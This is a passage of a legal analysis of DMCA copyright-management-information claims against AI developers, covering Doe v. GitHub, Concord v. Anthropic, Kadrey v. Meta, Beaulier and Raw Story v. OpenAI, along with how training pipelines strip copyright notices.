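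That does not follow, because if a company cuts the signature off a painting, the pictures it makes later don't restore it. Although Orrick called the issue "unsettled", he accepted the argument on 12 August 2024 and dismissed the CMI claims against Stability, Midjourney and the AI company Runway with prejudice.

Six weeks later, Tigar certified the identicality question for appeal. The artists kept the dismissed claims in their next complaint in case the appeal brought "a material change in law", according to Chat GPT Is Eating the World's *Sarah Andersen plaintiffs file 2d amended complaint* (2024). Under a later deal described in Skadden's *Digital Millennium Copyright Act Claims in AI-Training Cases* (2024), the artists voluntarily dismissed the CMI claims with prejudice, and the companies agreed not to cite the claims' absence from the complaint as a reason to oppose reconsidering them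 later.

Any claim that Stability's models violate Section 1202(b) by generating unsigned pictures in an artist's style is now hopeless in the Ninth Circuit. Mondaq's *Andersen plaintiffs strategically dismiss 1202(b) claims pending interlocutory appeal* says the plaintiffs could seek reconsideration if the court reversed Judge Tigar's ruling in Doe v. GitHub, but the court affirmed it.

The artists have a better argument about training. Orrick dismissed that claim only because the output was not identical, but identicality is no longer the test. Removal now matters, and the artists had alleged it. The ruling leaves them free to argue that this is a material change in law, even without a reversal. The companies would reply that the artists gave up these claims and that the programmers lost. They could also point out that the artists once told Orrick that image models need the text accompanying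 each picture to learn, which is hard to reconcile with a claim that training strips out captions.

There is still time to ask the court to reconsider. A federal judge can generally revise a ruling that covers only some of the claims until the whole case ends, and PayAuthors' *Judge Orrick pushes the class certification and summary judgment hearing* (2026) gives the new hearing date as 29 September 2027.

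### The music publishers' claim against Anthropic

*Concord v. Anthropic*, the music publishers' suit over song lyrics, will test the ruling sooner. Anthropic cited the ruling to Judge Eumi Lee on 17 September 2026, the day after it came out, to support its request for summary judgment on the CMI claim, according to PayAuthors' *Anthropic tells Judge Lee the Ninth Circuit's Doe v. GitHub ruling supports* (2026). In their own pending motion, the publishers ask Lee to hold that Anthropic infringed 499 lyrics by copying them in training and in answers from its chatbot, Claude.

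Unlike the programmers, the publishers have reached the stage of arguing from evidence, so they do not have to guess how the software works. Even so, Law360's *'I Can't Get An Answer'* reports that Lee complained at a hearing in late October about not getting clear answers on the categories of AI output at issue. The categories matter because the GitHub ruling defeats a CMI claim based only on a missing songwriter's name if Claude generated the lyric from its parameters. If Claude instead took the lyric from a web page and other software removed the name, Anthropic will need another defence.

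## Can plaintiffs still sue over copyright information stripped from training data?

The music publishers also allege that Anthropic removed copyright management information (CMI) from song lyrics before training Claude on them, a claim that does not depend on how Claude writes its answers. Plaintiffs in the Ninth Circuit can still bring claims based on this "input theory" because the court did not decide it, finding instead that the GitHub programmers had forfeited it. GitHub, Microsoft and OpenAI had argued that the theory was not before the court, so they can hardly say now that the court rejected it.

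The court's reason for rejecting the output theory even helps these plaintiffs. The decision depended on whether anyone had removed CMI "from a copy of an existing protected work", in Miller's words, and a web page saved on a developer's server is such a copy.

That leaves the theory open but not established. Trial judges in the Northern District of California have disagreed about input claims, mostly over what the developer intended and knew.

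### How a notice gets lost before training

Developers prepare training data in several steps, and a copyright notice can disappear at most of them. A plaintiff has to prove different things depending on the step at which the notice disappeared.

A crawler first saves the web page's code, which tells a browser what to display. The saved copy of the water investigation still has its byline, copyright line and link to the terms of use, so nobody has removed anything yet. Many developers skip this step and take pages from collections that others have made, such as Common Crawl, a public archive of the web, or The Pile, a ready-made training set. If the bylines were already missing from the collection, the developer did not remove them. The publisher would then have to rely on (b)(3) and show that the developer distributed the articles knowing that someone else had removed the bylines. So the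 plaintiff has to start by finding out who ran the software that removed them.

Next, an extraction program selects the text to keep, typically using features of each block of the page, such as its length and number of links. A paragraph about water pipes is long and has few links, but a copyright line is short and often sits in a row of links at the foot of the page, so the program may discard it with the menus. To prove removal, a plaintiff can run the same program on the same page and compare the output with the original. Several extraction programs are free to download, so a publisher can do this before suing, although the test doesn't show that the developer used the program.

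A developer can object that the extractor usually writes the article into a new file and leaves the saved page alone, so the new file "never contained" the byline, as the Ninth Circuit said of Copilot's answers. This argument is weak. Someone who crops the photographer's name out of a picture and saves the result as a second file has also left the original alone, but most people would say that they removed the name. Computers routinely delete things from documents this way. The Ninth Circuit has not ruled on this argument, though. The developer has a better one if it stored the reporter's name in a separate column of the same database, because the information still stays with the text.

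After extracting the text, developers clean it, including by deleting text that recurs on thousands of pages, because a model trained on the same sentence too often tends to repeat it. A newspaper prints its copyright line on every page, so a rule against repeated lines will delete it even if the engineer who wrote the rule never thought about copyright. A rule that searches for the © sign or the words "all rights reserved" has no purpose except to find copyright notices. Both rules remove the line, but Section 1202(b)(1) requires intentional removal, so the plaintiff will want to see the rule itself and the messages in which engineers discussed it.

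In code, programmers usually put the licence in a comment at the top of the file, and an AI developer may delete it because the same few paragraphs appear in countless other files. That is a sensible engineering reason, but a licence header is almost entirely CMI, and it is hard to delete one without knowing what it is. Many projects instead keep the licence in a separate file. If a developer collects only the code files, that looks more like failing to copy the notice than removing it.

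Training probably doesn't strengthen the claim, because it changes the model's parameters and leaves the training file unchanged, whether or not the file still contains the copyright notice. A plaintiff could argue that training removes a byline if the model retains the article's text without it, but that resembles the argument the GitHub programmers lost.

The double-scienter rule also requires the plaintiff to link the removal to infringement at each of these steps. Deleting a notice from a private file does not obviously hide anything, because no outsider would have seen the notice. *Concord v. Anthropic* is the main test of whether plaintiffs can overcome this difficulty.

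### How the music publishers got past a motion to dismiss

Eight music publishers, including Concord and companies in the Universal group, are suing Anthropic over about 500 songs. In March 2025, Judge Lee dismissed their copyright management information (CMI) claim and their claims that Anthropic was responsible for infringement by Claude's users, but let them amend, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Nixes Most of Music Publishers' AI Copyright Suit* (2025).

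The new complaint, filed a month later, was much more specific about software. The publishers alleged that Anthropic took lyrics from Common Crawl and The Pile and had a choice of two extraction programs, jusText and Newspaper. They described a comparison of the two on a web page with footnotes, a copyright owner's name and a "© 2019" notice. jusText kept all three, while Newspaper deleted them. The publishers say the developers considered this "a significant improvement", and that Anthropic's co-founders chose Newspaper because it was better at removing CMI.

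Lee refused to dismiss the amended claim on 6 October 2025 (US District Court for the Northern District of California, *Order Denying Motion to Dismiss First Amended Complaint*, 2025). For the purposes of that motion, Anthropic did not dispute that it had removed CMI intentionally. It argued only that the publishers had given no reason to think it knew the removal would conceal infringement. It said the comparison of the two programs might show that it wanted to remove CMI, but not why.

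The publishers' account of the motive is that if the training files had kept their copyright notices, Claude would sometimes have reproduced a notice with a lyric, showing users who owned the words. Without the notices, Claude can produce the lyric with no sign of where Anthropic got it. The publishers alleged that some of Anthropic's co-founders knew that language models memorise "A LOT" of their training data and "regurgitate" it. Lee found that this knowledge, combined with the choice of Newspaper, made it plausible that Anthropic had reasonable grounds to know it was concealing its own infringement.

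Anthropic had relied on *Tremblay v. OpenAI*, a 2024 case in which another judge in the same court dismissed book authors' CMI claims. Lee distinguished it on two grounds. The book authors had alleged intent without supporting facts, and the judge in that case was asking whether OpenAI had helped ChatGPT's users to infringe, while the publishers accuse Anthropic of hiding its own infringement. Plaintiffs who allege this kind of concealment need to plead only the developer's own copying and knowledge. They don't have to address what other people were likely to do, as they would if they alleged that the developer facilitated other people's infringement.

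Lee followed a March 2025 ruling in *Kadrey v. Meta* instead. The plaintiffs alleged that Meta removed CMI from its training data because it knew its model would otherwise be especially likely to memorise and output the CMI. Vanderbilt Law School's *Meta Faces Copyright Claims* recounts that Judge Chhabria found they had adequately alleged that Meta intentionally removed CMI to conceal infringement.

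Lee's inference is fair for a judge who must take the complaint as true, but it is not especially strong. Newspaper also deleted the footnotes, which nobody does to hide an infringement, so the developers may simply have wanted clean text. That would not be a complete defence, though, because the statute requires only that Anthropic had reasonable grounds to know what the removal would conceal, and it could have had those grounds even if it only wanted clean text.

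The publishers' argument that omitting copyright information conceals infringement is weaker when a user asks for a song by name. Someone who types in the title and the singer already knows roughly whose song it is, so leaving out the copyright line hides very little from them. The argument is stronger when a user asks for a new song about heartbreak and gets eight lines of an old one.

Lee also let the publishers proceed under (b)(3), on the theory that Anthropic stripped the notices during training and then distributed the lyrics through Claude's answers. She allowed this combined input and output claim 11 months before *Doe v. GitHub*, which left such claims unsettled. Anthropic had not disputed at that stage that it distributed lyrics without CMI, so Lee considered only what Anthropic knew. This part of the order is now vulnerable to the argument that Claude's answers are new works. That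 argument does not affect the (b)(1) claim, because it concerns what Anthropic did to the training files.

### What the two sides argue at summary judgment

The publishers now need evidence that CMI was removed. Anthropic moved for summary judgment on 20 April 2026 and argued that the CMI claim fails because the publishers have not shown any removal, according to PayAuthors' *Anthropic asks for summary judgment against the music publishers* (2026). Anthropic did not dispute removal in its 2025 motion.

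The publishers do not seek summary judgment on the CMI claim in their own March motion, Concord Music Group's *Motion for Partial Summary Judgment* (2026), so the best result they can get on that claim at this stage is a trial.

To get one, they need evidence for each step alleged in their complaint. They have to show that the pages Anthropic collected contained CMI. A licensed lyrics site may credit the songwriter and publisher, but a fan's web page may give only the words, leaving no CMI to remove. They also have to show that Newspaper, or a similar program, processed the pages containing their lyrics. Even good evidence that Anthropic preferred Newspaper would not prove that the program removed the credit from a particular song.

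Anthropic also says that it collected the lyrics along with a large amount of other web text. It argues this mainly to support fair use, but the point is also relevant to intent, since a company that did not know it was collecting lyrics could hardly have planned to hide their owners' names. The publishers can reply that Section 1202(b)(1) requires intent to remove CMI and does not mention intent towards any particular song. On that reading, choosing a program because it deletes copyright notices from every page would be enough to show intent.

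PayAuthors reports that when Anthropic gave Lee the GitHub ruling on 17 September, it said the decision bore on both sides' CMI arguments and offered to file a short brief about it. The publishers had already filed their opposition, and it is not clear whether they have responded to the ruling since. Their obvious answer is that the Ninth Circuit considered only Copilot's output. Anthropic's first motion to dismiss this case supports that answer, because in it Anthropic (2024) attacked a "training-based" claim and an "output-based" claim under separate headings. A ruling that disposes of the output-based claim does not obviously dispose of the training-based one.

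Judge Lee had planned to hear the motions on 15 July. In April the publishers tried to drop their claims about infringement by Claude's users, and Lee had two newer lyrics cases against Anthropic to coordinate. She paused all three cases for 90 days and moved the hearing to 21 October, according to ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Judge Lee stays Concord Music v. Anthropic I 90 days* (2026).

At the all-day October hearing, Lee appeared open to the argument that training Claude on lyrics is fair use and said that AI-produced "mash-up" lyrics might be too, according to Law360's *Anthropic's Lyric 'Mash Up' May Be Fair Use, Judge Says*. She did not rule, EconoTimes' *Anthropic Seeks Fair-Use Ruling on Claude's Training With Song Lyrics* (2026) notes, citing Reuters. At a further hearing on 30 October, she sounded less receptive and called Anthropic's fair use arguments "slippery", Law360 reports.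 No decision on the motions had emerged by early December 2026.

Fair use dominated the news coverage of both hearings, and it could decide the CMI claim without any finding about Newspaper. It decided the CMI claim in *Kadrey*, as *Meta copyright AI success in recent legal battles* (Sookman, 2025) describes.

### Why the 3D artist's claim failed

Austin Beaulier, a professional 3D artist, has so far had less success with a similar theory. He published 3D models under Creative Commons licences, which let others reuse a work on conditions such as crediting its creator. In March 2026 he filed four proposed class actions, against Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia and Roblox, according to AI Law Wiki's *Beaulier v NVIDIA et al*.

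Beaulier alleges that Meta used an academic dataset to locate his 3D models and millions of others, downloaded them from sites such as Sketchfab, and ran them through a machine-learning system that turned them into training inputs. The conversion allegedly kept "the expressive content" but dropped the attribution and licence details, according to the summary of the complaint in Loeb & Loeb's *Beaulier v. Meta* (2026). Beaulier says the AI systems therefore could not identify the licence conditions or comply with them.

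Judge Charles Breyer dismissed Beaulier's suit against Meta in August 2026 for two reasons, according to MLex's *Meta wins dismissal of AI training copyright suit, but amendment permitted* (2026). Beaulier had not plausibly alleged that Meta removed the copyright information intentionally. He had also alleged only that Meta moved the models around or used them internally, not that it transferred them to anyone outside the company.

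The lack of intent is the more serious defect for other plaintiffs, since every input claim under (b)(1) requires intent. The complaint in *Beaulier v. Meta Platforms Inc* (2026) suggests the difficulty when it accuses Meta of "removal or failure to preserve" the information. A program that reads only the shape and surface of a 3D model will ignore the field with the artist's name, without anyone having to make a decision about the name. That is a failure to preserve CMI, but Section 1202(b) does not require anyone to preserve it. The publishers' complaint was stronger on intent because it alleged that Anthropic had a program that kept the notices but chose one that did not.

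Breyer's point about internal use matters less to plaintiffs in general, because only (b)(3) requires distribution. If the (b)(3) claim did require Meta to send the models elsewhere, the publishers would again be better placed, because they have examples of Claude giving users their lyrics. But those examples are output, so they bring back the dispute over whether Claude's output is a new work.

Breyer gave Beaulier 21 days to amend, so the deadline fell in mid-September, around the time of the GitHub ruling. It is not clear whether he filed a new complaint. If he did, the ruling helps him somewhat on removal, since a downloaded 3D model is a copy of an existing work, but it doesn't help him show intent. It would help him more to find out which conversion software Meta used and whether it had a setting for keeping the credits.

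The same weaknesses may defeat Beaulier's other suits. In June, Microsoft asked a federal court in Washington state, also in the Ninth Circuit, to dismiss his case against it. Microsoft argued that he had not alleged that the company removed copyright information from his content or shared his works, according to *Microsoft Looks To Ax 3D Artist's Copyright Info AI Suit* (Adlin, 2026).

### The next rulings on the input theory

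As of early December 2026, no trial court in the circuit is known to have applied *Doe v. GitHub* to an input claim or distinguished it. On November 4, a California federal judge dismissed music publishers' claims against Anthropic and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, over more than 20,000 songs, with permission to amend. That decision probably isn't relevant here, because Law360's *Anthropic And CEO Beat Lyric Infringement Claims, For Now* describes the claims as infringement claims.

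If Lee does not reach the point in the *Concord* case, she will probably face it in a suit by the music company BMG, which also accuses Anthropic of removing CMI. Anthropic asked her on 13 October to dismiss that claim in full. According to PayAuthors' *Anthropic asks the court to dismiss BMG's lyrics-output claim* (2026), Anthropic relies on the GitHub ruling for the part of the claim about Claude's output. It argues separately that BMG has not plausibly alleged that Anthropic removed CMI from BMG's compositions during training, or that it had the required state of mind. Anthropic would hardly need the separate argument if the GitHub ruling had ruled out the input theory.

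BMG alleges that Anthropic stripped copyright management information from "torrented works", meaning files downloaded through a file-sharing network. This could be easier to prove than removal from a web page, because if Anthropic downloaded a songbook and deleted its copyright page, it clearly removed a notice. But BMG would have to show that its songs were in such a book, and Anthropic says the complaint falls short on this point.

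The concealment argument may also be weaker for BMG than it was for the publishers in 2025. It depends on Claude reproducing lyrics, because removing a copyright notice conceals nothing if the lyric never appears. Anthropic points out that BMG's six examples of output all come from a 2023 declaration by the *Concord* publishers' investigator, and that BMG itself says later models have stronger safeguards. BMG can answer that what matters is what Anthropic had reason to know when it stripped copyright information from the files, before it built those safeguards. That answer works for the early versions of Claude, but less well for any model Anthropic trained after it started blocking lyrics.

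Plaintiffs have continued to sue over the removal of copyright management information (CMI) since the GitHub ruling. In October, another music company accused Anthropic of pirating songs from the internet and removing their CMI to train Claude, according to Law360's *Music Co. Accuses Anthropic Of Training Claude On Catalog*. Judge Lee has set the BMG hearing for 24 February 2027.

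## What does the ruling change for book authors?

The ruling changes little for book authors. *Doe v. GitHub* bars claims about a model's output, but authors who sue over copyright management information (CMI) mostly complain that a developer downloaded their books and cut out the copyright notices before training on them. That meets the Ninth Circuit's requirement that CMI be removed from an existing copy. The bigger obstacle for these authors is *Kadrey v. Meta*, in which a trial judge held in June 2025 that a CMI claim fails if the training was fair use.

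### Which authors brought a CMI claim

Most book authors suing AI companies never pleaded a DMCA claim. ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Updated master chart of copyright, DMCA and other claims* (2026) lists the claims in US copyright suits against AI companies at the end of March 2026. The chart marks dismissed claims with an asterisk rather than removing them (ChatGPT Is Eating the World, 2025, describing an earlier edition), so a blank usually means that the plaintiffs did not plead the claim.

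Authors and publishers have since filed three more large class actions that include CMI claims. In May, five publishers and the novelist Scott Turow sued Meta, and the last of the six counts in their *Class Action Complaint and Demand for Jury Trial* (2026) is for removing CMI. On 2 July, textbook authors led by the mathematician Michael Sullivan also sued Meta, and their *Class Action Complaint* (2026) includes a CMI claim. On 10 July, Hachette, Cengage, Elsevier and Turow sued Google in New York, according to The Next Web's *Publishers sue Google over Gemini AI training*. Their *Class Action Complaint and Demand for Jury Trial* (2026) also has a CMI count.

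| CMI claim | Suits by authors and book publishers |
|---|---|
| None listed | Authors Guild v. OpenAI; Bartz v. Anthropic; Nazemian v. Nvidia; In re Mosaic LLM; Hendrix v. Apple; In re Salesforce; Lyon v. Adobe; Bird v. Microsoft; Cambronne v. Anthropic |
| Dismissed early | Tremblay v. OpenAI and Silverman v. OpenAI |
| Lost at summary judgment | Kadrey v. Meta |
| Pleaded, with no known dismissal | In re Google Generative AI; Denial v. OpenAI; Entrepreneur Media v. Meta; Cognella v. Meta; Cognella v. Anthropic; Chicken Soup for the Soul v. Anthropic; Sullivan v. Meta; Elsevier v. Meta; Hachette v. Google |

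The table is incomplete. ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Map of Copyright Litigation v. AI cos in United States* (2026) counted 138 suits by 29 August, and more have followed.

The Authors Guild supported the programmers' appeal in *Doe v. GitHub*, but its own suit against OpenAI is in the first row of the table, probably because commercial publishers usually register their books. Their authors can therefore sue for infringement directly, while CMI claims attract people who have not registered their copyrights.

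A CMI claim is more useful to authors who register late. Authors Alliance's *AI class action litigation update* (2026) quotes a class definition proposed in the litigation against Meta. The class would cover only works registered within five years of publication and either before Meta copied them or within three months of publication. A self-published novelist who never registered would be outside it.

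*Tremblay* is the clearest early loss for book authors. The judge dismissed their claims for removing copyright management information (CMI) and for distributing works without it. The authors had failed to support their allegation of intent, which is a separate issue from whether copies must be identical. *Doe v. GitHub* therefore gives them no new argument for reviving either claim.

### The script that allegedly cut out copyright notices

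Thirteen authors, including Richard Kadrey, Sarah Silverman and Ta-Nehisi Coates, are suing Meta over its language model Llama. Meta trained it on books from "shadow libraries", websites that offer pirated copies. In November 2023, Judge Vince Chhabria dismissed every claim Meta had challenged, leaving only the claim over copying the books to train Llama, according to PayAuthors' *Kadrey v. Meta, 2023* (2026). The authors later brought a better claim over copyright management information (CMI).

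Sullivan and the other textbook authors describe the alleged removal in the most detail. They say Meta wrote a script that went through the beginning and end of each pirated book and deleted ISBNs, copyright notices, the © symbol, the words "all rights reserved" and warnings that unauthorised copying is infringement. If such a script exists, the removal is not in doubt and would be hard to call an accident.

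Purpose is harder to establish. In March 2025, the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Motion to Dismiss* (2025) let the Kadrey authors' claim proceed, but on only one theory. In the order, Chhabria rejected their argument that removing CMI helped Meta infringe by making the books better training data, reasoning that better data does not make infringement any easier. He also found that they had not adequately alleged that the removal helped anyone other than Meta infringe.

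The surviving theory was that Meta allegedly removed the notices to keep Llama from reciting them and revealing to the public what it had been trained on. Chhabria thought this inference was reasonable but "not particularly strong". Meta objected that it had already disclosed one dataset containing copyrighted books, and he replied that it could still have had reason to hide the others. Judge Lee later let the music publishers pursue the concealment theory against Anthropic.

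On this theory, Meta violated the DMCA by deleting the copyright notices, so *Doe v. GitHub* does not affect the claim. Llama's output is relevant only to why Meta would want the notices removed.

### If training is fair use, is there anything to conceal?

Judge Chhabria of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California ruled on fair use first. In *Kadrey v. Meta Platforms, Inc* (2025), decided on 25 June, he found that training Llama was highly transformative, meaning that Meta used the books for a very different purpose than the authors did. He thought AI-written books might still harm authors by flooding the market. But Meta won because these authors "presented no meaningful evidence on market dilution at all" (quoted in Sookman).

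Two days later, the *Order Granting Meta's Motion for Partial Summary Judgment* (2025) resolved the CMI claim in Meta's favor. Chhabria reasoned mainly that the removal must be linked to infringement, and Section 107 of the Copyright Act provides that a fair use "is not an infringement of copyright". Because Meta's copying was a fair use, there was no infringement for the removal to conceal.

Chhabria added two arguments from the design of the law. First, Congress would hardly have excused people who make fair use of a work and then made them liable for deleting some "boilerplate". Second, removing CMI can be a crime if it is wilful and done for profit, and he found it "inconceivable" that Congress meant to punish someone for assisting a lawful use.

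Bersh is right that the text of Section 1202 has no fair use defence, but Chhabria's reasoning did not require one. The plaintiff has to prove a connection to infringement, and Chhabria reads fair use as ruling out that connection. The two positions lead to different results only when the defendant's copying was fair use and no infringement by anyone else was expected.

His argument has a limit because the statute refers to infringement "of any right" under copyright law, so a finding that training is fair use does not rule out every infringement that a missing notice might conceal. Suppose a developer trains lawfully on a novel and its chatbot then gives users three whole chapters. If those chapters infringe, the missing copyright page may help hide that infringement. The Kadrey authors could not use this argument because, as the law firm Reed Smith notes, they had failed to prove that Meta's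 models reproduced their works.

They had a better candidate in torrenting, a way of downloading files in which each user's computer also sends pieces to other users. Chhabria had not decided whether Meta distributed the authors' books this way or whether doing so would be fair use. In a footnote to the CMI order, he held that it made no difference, because there was no evidence that Llama would have revealed that Meta was sending books to other users even if it had recited copyright pages. That reasoning is persuasive about uploading but less so about downloading, since a model that recites the copyright page of a book Meta never bought would at least give people a reason to ask where Meta got it. Chhabria did not have to consider this, because he had already treated the downloads as part of the fair use.

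### Does it matter what Meta believed at the time?

Meta trained the first three generations of Llama before any US court had decided whether training a chatbot on books is fair use. Since a CMI claim depends on the defendant's state of mind, an author can argue that a court should judge Meta by what it knew when it ran the script that removed CMI, not by a fair use ruling issued years later.

*Murphy v. Millennium Radio Group*, a 2015 decision by a federal judge in New Jersey, supports part of this. The judge allowed a CMI claim despite fair use, partly because a person can intend to assist an infringement that never takes place. Chhabria rejected *Murphy*, reasoning that fair use is different from an infringement that never takes place because the defendant has done everything it planned to do, and all of it was lawful.

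Chhabria has the stronger argument. If a clerk shreds papers to hide what he thinks is a theft, but the company owned the goods all along, he has concealed no theft. He meant to hide one, but his belief was false. The statute requires a person to know, or have reasonable grounds to know, that the act will conceal an infringement, so it does not punish a mistaken attempt.

The timing argument is stronger where fair use depends on things that have not happened yet. Whether a model harms the market for books depends partly on what people do with it after its release. The Ninth Circuit's test in *Stevens v. CoreLogic* requires a likelihood of future infringement, so a judge could ask how likely it was, when Meta ran the script, that its copying would turn out to be unfair. Chhabria also left open whether Llama harms authors, finding only that 13 of them had not proved it. Still, most judges would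 probably resist awarding damages for concealing an infringement to someone who has just failed to show that there was one.

Chhabria's argument about intent is the weakest part of the order. He relied on Ninth Circuit precedent that a person who reasonably believes a use is fair does not infringe wilfully. But civil liability under Section 1202(b) requires only reasonable grounds to know of an infringement, which need not be wilful. He also limited the argument to defendants who actually believed their use was fair, but cited no evidence in the order of what Meta believed. The textbook authors allege that Meta's employees called its sources illegal pirate sites and worried about being treated as accomplices.

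Judging intent as of the time of removal can also help developers. A company that loses on fair use in 2027 could argue that in 2023 it had good reason to expect to win, and so had no reasonable grounds to know that it was concealing an infringement.

No other judge has to follow the order, and even Chhabria refused on 30 March 2026 to dismiss a CMI claim against Meta by Entrepreneur Media, a publisher of business books and magazines, according to ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Judge Chhabria denies Meta’s motion to dismiss Entrepreneur Media’s contributory infringement claim* (2026). That is consistent with his ruling in *Kadrey*, which depended on the evidence about fair use, because a new plaintiff may have better evidence.

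### The CMI ruling is not yet on appeal

On 8 June 2026 the Kadrey authors asked Chhabria for permission to appeal early, by the same procedure that took *Doe v. GitHub* to the Ninth Circuit. The parties' *Joint Case Management Statement* (2026) sets out the question they proposed, which is whether a company that copies books from a shadow library can rely on fair use because it later trains an AI system on them. They did not include the CMI ruling. They also left out market dilution, which they reserved for a later appeal, as ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Kadrey asks Judge Chhabria to certify for interlocutory appeal to 9th Circuit* (2026) reports.

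Their main ground was that judges disagreed. Two days before Chhabria ruled for Meta, Judge William Alsup had ruled in *Bartz v. Anthropic* that training on lawfully bought books was fair use but that keeping a permanent library of pirated ones was not. Alsup also wrote that piracy of this kind is "inherently, irredeemably infringing", even if the company uses the copies for training straight away. Meta (2026) replied that the authors had left out his next sentence, in which he said he need not decide the case on that rule. Meta is right that Alsup relied on Anthropic's library, but he had also plainly stated a view on the broader question that differs from Chhabria's.

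On 8 July, Chhabria refused permission for an interlocutory appeal. He called the issue "a difficult one" and said that Alsup "makes a good point", but he expected a final judgment soon in at least one of the cases against Meta. The Ninth Circuit could then take the questions together, "as part of a tidy package" (ChatGPT Is Eating the World, *Judge Chhabria denies Kadrey book authors’ motion to seek an interlocutory appeal*, 2026).

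After a final judgment, the authors can normally challenge the earlier rulings in their case, including the one on CMI. They might win on CMI without arguing much about it, because Chhabria's order depends on his fair use ruling and would lose its basis if that ruling were reversed. Even if the decision were narrower, holding that training is fair use but downloading from pirate sources is not, there would still be an infringement that the missing notices could have concealed.

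### Fair use and piracy matter more to authors

Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle the piracy claims in *Bartz*, according to MediaPost's *Authors Seek To Appeal Pro-Meta Ruling Over AI Training*. *Bartz* had no copyright management information (CMI) claim. The remaining dispute in *Kadrey* is also about piracy, mainly whether Meta distributed the books while torrenting them. In October 2026, another 231 authors filed four suits against Meta. They allege torrenting and the scanning of printed books, according to PayAuthors' *231 authors file four parallel suits against Meta over Llama and Muse* (2026).

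A CMI claim could still increase the damages authors receive, because its minimum award is higher than the minimum for infringement. But under Chhabria's reasoning, authors can collect that award only if they also defeat the fair use defense, or show that the missing notices helped or hid some other infringement.

The newer plaintiffs seem to have learned from *Kadrey*. Sullivan and the other textbook authors stress that instructors formally adopt textbooks and that publishers sell them in successive editions, which should make lost sales easier to trace than for novels. Turow and the five publishers allege that Llama produces near-verbatim copies, replacement textbook chapters and imitations of particular authors. They need this evidence to defeat fair use, which would also remove Chhabria's objection to their CMI claim.

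Book authors may have to persuade Chhabria himself. Their case moved from New York to the Northern District of California on 25 September 2026, nine days after the GitHub ruling, according to *Meta Generative AI Copyright Litigation*, a page by Keller Rohrback, one of their law firms. The new case number ends in Chhabria's initials, which suggests the case was assigned to him.

The move also makes their CMI claim subject to *Doe v. GitHub*. The ruling should do that claim little harm, because they accuse Meta of stripping CMI from books it had downloaded. It is a greater threat to (b)(3) claims, such as the one in the consolidated suit against Google, to the extent that they treat a chatbot's answer as a copy distributed without its CMI.

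## How does the Second Circuit's Raw Story ruling differ?

OpenAI was a defendant in both appeals. It won *Doe v. GitHub* in September 2026, when the Ninth Circuit found that the programmers had standing but rejected their claim. It lost *Raw Story v. OpenAI* eleven weeks later, when the Second Circuit held, by two votes to one, that the news outlets Raw Story and AlterNet have standing to sue over the removal of copyright management information (CMI) from their articles. The Second Circuit did not decide whether OpenAI had broken the law.

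### A complaint with one claim

Raw Story and AlterNet sued OpenAI on 28 February 2024, the same day as The Intercept and with a nearly identical complaint, according to Law360's *Raw Story Media, Inc. et al v. OpenAI Inc. et al*. They had published more than 400,000 articles online, according to Loeb & Loeb's *Raw Story Media, Inc. v. OpenAI, Inc* (2024). They alleged that OpenAI trained ChatGPT on thousands of these articles after removing the authors' names, titles and other CMI.

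The outlets' only claim was for intentional removal under (b)(1). Reuters' *OpenAI must face part of Intercept lawsuit over AI training* (2025) points out that, unlike other plaintiffs, they did not argue that OpenAI had infringed their copyrights. Patton (2026), in *US Appeals Court Reopens News Outlets' Copyright Suit Against OpenAI*, nevertheless describes the suit as one for copyright infringement. The distinction later divided the appeal judges, because the majority found the outlets' injury in copying that the outlets had not sued over.

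### Why the trial judge dismissed it

In April 2024, OpenAI asked the court to dismiss the suit, arguing that the outlets had not shown they were harmed. The leading case on that subject is *TransUnion v. Ramirez*, in which a credit-reporting company wrongly flagged 8,185 people as possible matches for a government list of terrorists and drug traffickers. The Supreme Court let 1,853 of them claim damages because the company had sent their reports to other businesses. The other 6,332 could not, because the error had stayed in the company's files. The Court compared them to someone defamed in a letter that the writer keeps in a desk drawer.

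Sterne Kessler's *Newsrooms vs. Neural Nets* (2025) quotes *TransUnion*'s requirement that a concrete harm have "a close relationship" to one that American courts have traditionally recognised. The two harms need not match exactly, but the plaintiff must identify an older kind of lawsuit based on a similar harm.

Judge Colleen McMahon dismissed the case on 7 November 2024. The outlets could not allege that ChatGPT had given anyone their work without its CMI, and McMahon held that use in training was not, by itself, the harm Section 1202 is meant to prevent, as Debevoise's *Journalists' Lack of Harm Fatal to DMCA Claims Against AI Developer* (2024) explains. The claim for damages therefore failed. An injunction required a substantial risk of future harm, and McMahon thought ChatGPT was unlikely to repeat one of the outlets' articles because it had been trained on so much other text. She also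 thought the outlets' real grievance was that OpenAI had used their journalism without paying for it.

### Three failed attempts to save the suit

McMahon refused the outlets permission to replead for the time being, but let them apply for it if they explained why their changes would not be futile. The law firms' summaries each give only part of this. Loeb & Loeb reports that she refused to let them replead, and Debevoise that she allowed them to try.

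The plaintiffs applied to amend their complaint, adding details of how OpenAI had put their articles into its training sets. OpenAI (2024) opposed the application that December. McMahon denied it on 3 April 2025 because the new details still did not show concrete harm, according to Bloomberg Law's *Raw Story Denied Opportunity to Amend OpenAI Copyright Suit* (2025).

By then Judge Jed Rakoff, in the same courthouse, had reached the opposite result. He let The Intercept's removal claim against OpenAI proceed on 21 November 2024, two weeks after McMahon's dismissal, and explained why the following February in an *Opinion and Order*. In a passage that Loeb & Loeb quote, he found that The Intercept's injury involved "the same kind of property-based harms traditionally actionable in copyright". The right to keep CMI on a work is fairly new, but in Rakoff's view it protects the same incentive to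 create that copyright always has. He did not mention McMahon's decision, an omission that ChatGPT Is Eating the World described as curious.

The suits against OpenAI were then combined before Judge Sidney Stein, who held in April 2025 that several other publishers had standing to bring CMI claims (Southern District of New York, 2025). Raw Story and AlterNet asked him to reconsider McMahon's rulings. Raw Story Media argued that the two were now the "outliers" because every other plaintiff in the combined litigation had survived the same challenge. Stein refused on 18 June 2025, which did not necessarily mean he agreed with McMahon. But the result was hard to defend as fair, because The Intercept could pursue its removal claim while Raw Story could not, although they had filed nearly the same complaint on the same day.

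### The judge's question about copying

The outlets appealed in July 2025 and asked the Second Circuit whether their harm was close enough to a historically recognized one, according to ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *In re OpenAI Inc. Copyright Infringement Litigation (Raw Story Media)*. They also asked whether, if it was not, they could at least obtain evidence from OpenAI about where their articles had gone. This second question was a fallback in case the court agreed with McMahon that someone outside OpenAI had to have received the text.

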